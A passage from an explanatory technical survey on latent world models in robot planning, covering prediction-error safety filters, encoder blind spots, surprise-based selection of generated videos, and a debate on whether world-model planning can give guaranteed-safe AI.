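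This check is about as close as a planner can get to a surprise score before acting. It uses another network, trained on the same recordings, to test whether a plan agrees with the model's prediction, so it could miss a mistake that both networks have learned.

Replanning from a fresh picture also repairs many bad plans. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) counted failures in 600 navigation episodes on Wall and PointMaze. The standard planner had failed in 179 of them after its first plan but in only 33 after its third. Replanning helped much less on Push-T, a block-pushing task, where one model's failures fell from 23 to 19 out of 150.

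Yin and colleagues also estimated what share of failures was due to the search rather than the model. They kept each world model, its cost function and the amount of computing the same, but searched over one action per prediction step instead of five. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so a different search could avoid at least 55% of them. This doesn't contradict the results of Tian and colleagues, because Yin and colleagues count any failure that another planner could have avoided as a search error, even if the model overrated the chosen plan.

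The balance between search failures and scoring failures may be different in harder tasks. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) reports tests of two world models on 42 kinds of robot task, including closing drawers and sliding plates. Its diagnostic test attributed all 246 failures of the cross-entropy method to the scoring of plans rather than to the search.

### Prediction error as a warning

Once the robot moves, prediction error can show that the world model is going wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses this error in a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action and can replace it with a safer one.

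Their filter starts from a learned safety value V(z), which estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it does everything it can to stay safe from state z onwards. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. Leaving out a discount used in training, the value satisfies

$$V(z_t)=\min\left\{l(z_t),\ \max_a V(z_{t+1})\right\}$$

where l is negative in states that already count as failures, such as a collision. The robot learns V inside the world model, so if the model underestimates how fast a car moves, V will be too optimistic near obstacles.

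To allow for this, the filter measures the latest prediction error at every step:

$$e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\|_2$$

It then draws a region around the next predicted state, with a radius q that depends on the errors so far, and looks for the worst state inside it:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_z V(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|_2\le \min(q_{t+1},q_{\max})$$

If this worst value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action; otherwise, a safety policy takes over. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted next state has a value of 0.40. With a small region, the worst value might be 0.30, and the robot carries out the action. After a few large errors, the region grows and the worst value might fall to 0.10. The safety policy then takes over, even though the value of the predicted state is still above the threshold.

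The radius comes from a method called adaptive conformal inference. It is roughly the error that a share 1 − α_t of the past errors stayed below, and α_t changes after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here err_t is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). With the researchers' settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t from 0.20 to 0.16, so the next radius covers 84% of past errors instead of 80%. A hit raises α_t from 0.20 to 0.21. The cap q_max, which comes from separate test runs, keeps the search away from states that make no physical sense.

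Fixed thresholds flagged every normal landing on a solid platform in the falling-sphere experiment. Cao and Bansal's method avoids this problem because it doesn't have to classify events as impossible. A large error makes the filter more cautious whatever caused it, but the robot needs to act differently only if a dangerous state is nearby.

### The slippery car and the robot arm

Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simulated car that drives 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone. The world model had learned from 1,500 drives without such a zone. When the car entered it, the prediction error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle in time. In the example they show, the cars with the other filters crashed.

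One of the other filters, UNISafe, compares the predictions of several predictors and treats a state as unsafe if they differ too much. In the slippery zone they hardly differed, because the predictors had learned from the same drives and made the same mistake. For example, if five predictors expect the car to move between 0.99 and 1.01 metres and it moves 1.5 metres, they disagree by at most 2 centimetres but are all wrong by about half a metre. Another filter, ACoFi, checks whether the safety value is consistent with later estimates of it. It also gave no warning, because those estimates came from the same wrong model.

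A simulated robot arm then had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. The researchers also made the world model less reliable by delaying its pictures or changing the length of its time steps. Under these conditions, their filter had the most successes, but UNISafe had fewer failures, partly because it stopped so often that the arm frequently got stuck.

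In the hardware tests, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded movements, so they knew which ones would fail without a filter. When they replayed a sudden jerk that threw the tomato, both their filter and UNISafe prevented many of the failures. When they delayed the pictures, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as theirs.

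Disagreement has the important advantage of needing no observed outcome, so a planner can use it to reject a plan before the robot moves. In experiments on Wall, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors and raised the success rate from 39% to 61%. Prediction error can reveal mistakes that all the predictors share, but only after at least one has shown up in the real world, which may be too late if the first mistake causes an accident.

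### What the guarantee covers

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error can exceed the radius. Let m be the share of steps in which this happens during a run of T steps, counting the radius after the cap. With a probability of at least 1 − α_cal,

$$m \le \alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where α_traj and α_cal are the tolerances used to set the cap. The settings for the simulated arm were α = 0.2, α_traj = 0.1, α_cal = 0.05 and λ = 0.05. In a run of 100 steps, the limit is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.47. With a probability of at least 95%, then, the error exceeds the radius in no more than 47% of the steps. For very long runs, this falls to 30%.

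The guarantee is thus fairly loose, and it covers prediction errors rather than safety. All the misses could happen in the seconds before a collision. Even if the true state is always inside the region, the learned value V may be wrong there, or the safety policy may fail. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the ones used to set the cap, which may stop being true once the filter changes what the robot does. Cao and Bansal say their method reacts to errors and offers no formal guarantee of safety.

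### When safe and unsafe scenes look alike

A safety filter also depends on what information the encoder keeps. If a safe scene and an unsafe one have the same representation, any filter that uses only this representation has to treat them alike. This is the distinction requirement for a coherent world model, and failing it here could lead to a collision.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, built a case where this happens. A planner steers a ball through a maze, and a block sits in a different place each time. The camera shows the block, but the planner's encoder had learned mainly to predict what happens next and kept almost no information about the block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The safety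 filter failed to tell the two scenes apart in every pair, refusing the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepting it in both scenes of the other 116.

They compared three filters. One used the planner's representation, another used an encoder that learned to predict both the next state and whether an action was safe, and the last used a separate encoder that learned only about safety. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

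| Encoder used by the filter | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, if the block was the danger | Scene pairs told apart | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the planner's own | 30% | 15% | 0% | 39% |
| trained on prediction and safety | 32% | 12% | 10% | 32% |
| trained on safety alone | 16% | 3% | 86% | 72% |

The filter that couldn't detect the block still met its target, accepting 1.8% of all unsafe actions, because most of the danger came from the walls, which it handled well. The average over all dangers therefore hid its failure on the block. With the filter that had its own encoder, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter, and collisions with the block fell from 11% of episodes to 1%. However, this filter allowed more collisions with walls than the other two (6% against 1% or less).

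Prediction error probably wouldn't have given an early warning here. If both the predicted and observed representations omit the block, they can match perfectly until the ball hits the block. Searching for the worst nearby state may not help either, because nearby representations may also omit the block.

Another limit of the 2% target is that Mootz and colleagues set the thresholds using random actions. They note that the guarantee has yet to be extended to actions chosen by a planner. This is a serious gap because a planner may favour exactly the actions that a model gets wrong.

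### Choosing generated videos by surprise

One model's surprise can also help choose among outcomes generated by another. In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had video generators make 16 versions of the same scene and kept the one that gave V-JEPA 2 the lowest surprise score. They measured surprise as one minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and observed representations, averaged over windows of the video.

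They tested this on PhysicsIQ, which compares generated videos with recordings of what really happened:

| Generator and starting point | Score without selection | Score of the least surprising of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1, from a three-second clip | 55.2 | 60.3 |
| MAGI-1, from one frame | 29.8 | 36.6 |
| Sora 2, from one frame | 42.3 | 46.4 |

When MAGI-1 started from a clip, using the score to steer generation as well as to choose among the videos raised its result to 62.0. Selection by the multimodal language model Qwen3-VL changed results by less than one point. People also slightly preferred the physics of the selected videos. Excluding ties, the steered and selected MAGI-1 videos won 55% of comparisons on PhysicsIQ and 59% on another benchmark, VideoPhy.

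A model near chance on IntPhys 2 is still useful here because the 16 videos can differ in many large ways, such as objects that melt or jump, while the two videos in a matched IntPhys 2 pair differ only in one carefully hidden event.

V-JEPA 2 does not take the prompt as input, so the video with the lowest surprise score may not match the prompt. For MAGI-1 on VideoPhy, selection raised the share of videos that an automatic judge rated physically consistent from 25% to 33%, but lowered the share that matched the prompt from 54% to 45%. V-JEPA 2 also captures little about weight and friction. Sudden events, such as a bottle overflowing or a match bursting a balloon, remained a problem, as did mirrors and siphons. Sudden events are hard to predict even when they are physically correct, so selecting for low surprise may reject accurate videos of them.

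A low surprise score here means that a video matches V-JEPA 2's predictions, which may be wrong. If the generator's videos contain the same errors, selection will favour them. One generator's score rose from 27.8 when selecting from two videos to 32.9 when selecting from 16, so selection was still helping at that scale. A search over thousands of videos would be a harder test, because it would have more chances to find an unrealistic video with a low surprise score.

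### The case for safety through explicit world models

Some researchers see planning with a world model as a way to make AI safer. In a 2022 position paper, Yann LeCun, who introduced the approach behind V-JEPA and LeWorldModel, proposed machines that use a world model to find the actions with the lowest cost. This objective-driven design can include safety rules in the cost, so the machine would reject a plan that breaks them before acting on it. People could also change the rules without retraining the world model.

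*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter that already does a small version of this. A user shows a robot a picture of a situation to avoid, such as objects in one part of a table, and can later replace the picture. The statistical guarantee covers how well the system recognises situations similar to the picture, but not the safety value used to decide whether the filter steps in. The researchers assume that errors in this value are small.

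*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets a higher standard. It proposes combining a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. The world model should cover every possible future effect that matters for the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything. Where feasible, it should err on the side of caution.

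To see how much this asks of the model, let δ be the highest probability of a violation that the verifier allows for a plan, according to the world model. Let ε be the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any event under that plan. Then

$$P(\text{violation in the real world})\le \delta+\epsilon$$

If δ is 0.1% and ε is 5%, the limit is 5.1%, so a stricter proof would hardly lower it. And ε has to be small for the plan the planner chooses. A surprise test measures, at best, the average ε over ordinary situations, which isn't enough.

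In the slippery car example, a proof based on the original world model could correctly show that the car would stop in time at its normal speed, but the car could still crash in the slippery zone. A more cautious model that accounted for higher speeds everywhere would cover this danger, but only if someone had thought of slippery ground beforehand. It would also keep the car further from obstacles on dry ground.

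Supporters can reply that researchers may learn to measure and reduce this gap. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn two models, a predictive one and a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse, and correct both as they gain experience. Its argument rests partly on earlier work in which researchers could measure the error that the simplification introduced.

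Critics have also questioned the objective itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to LeCun in 2023 that the design could lead to safe and kind machines only if someone first solved the hard technical problem of giving them the right motivations. A perfect world model wouldn't solve this problem, because it would only predict what each plan leads to. The planner would still choose the plan that scored best on its objective, even if the people who wrote that objective had left out something important.
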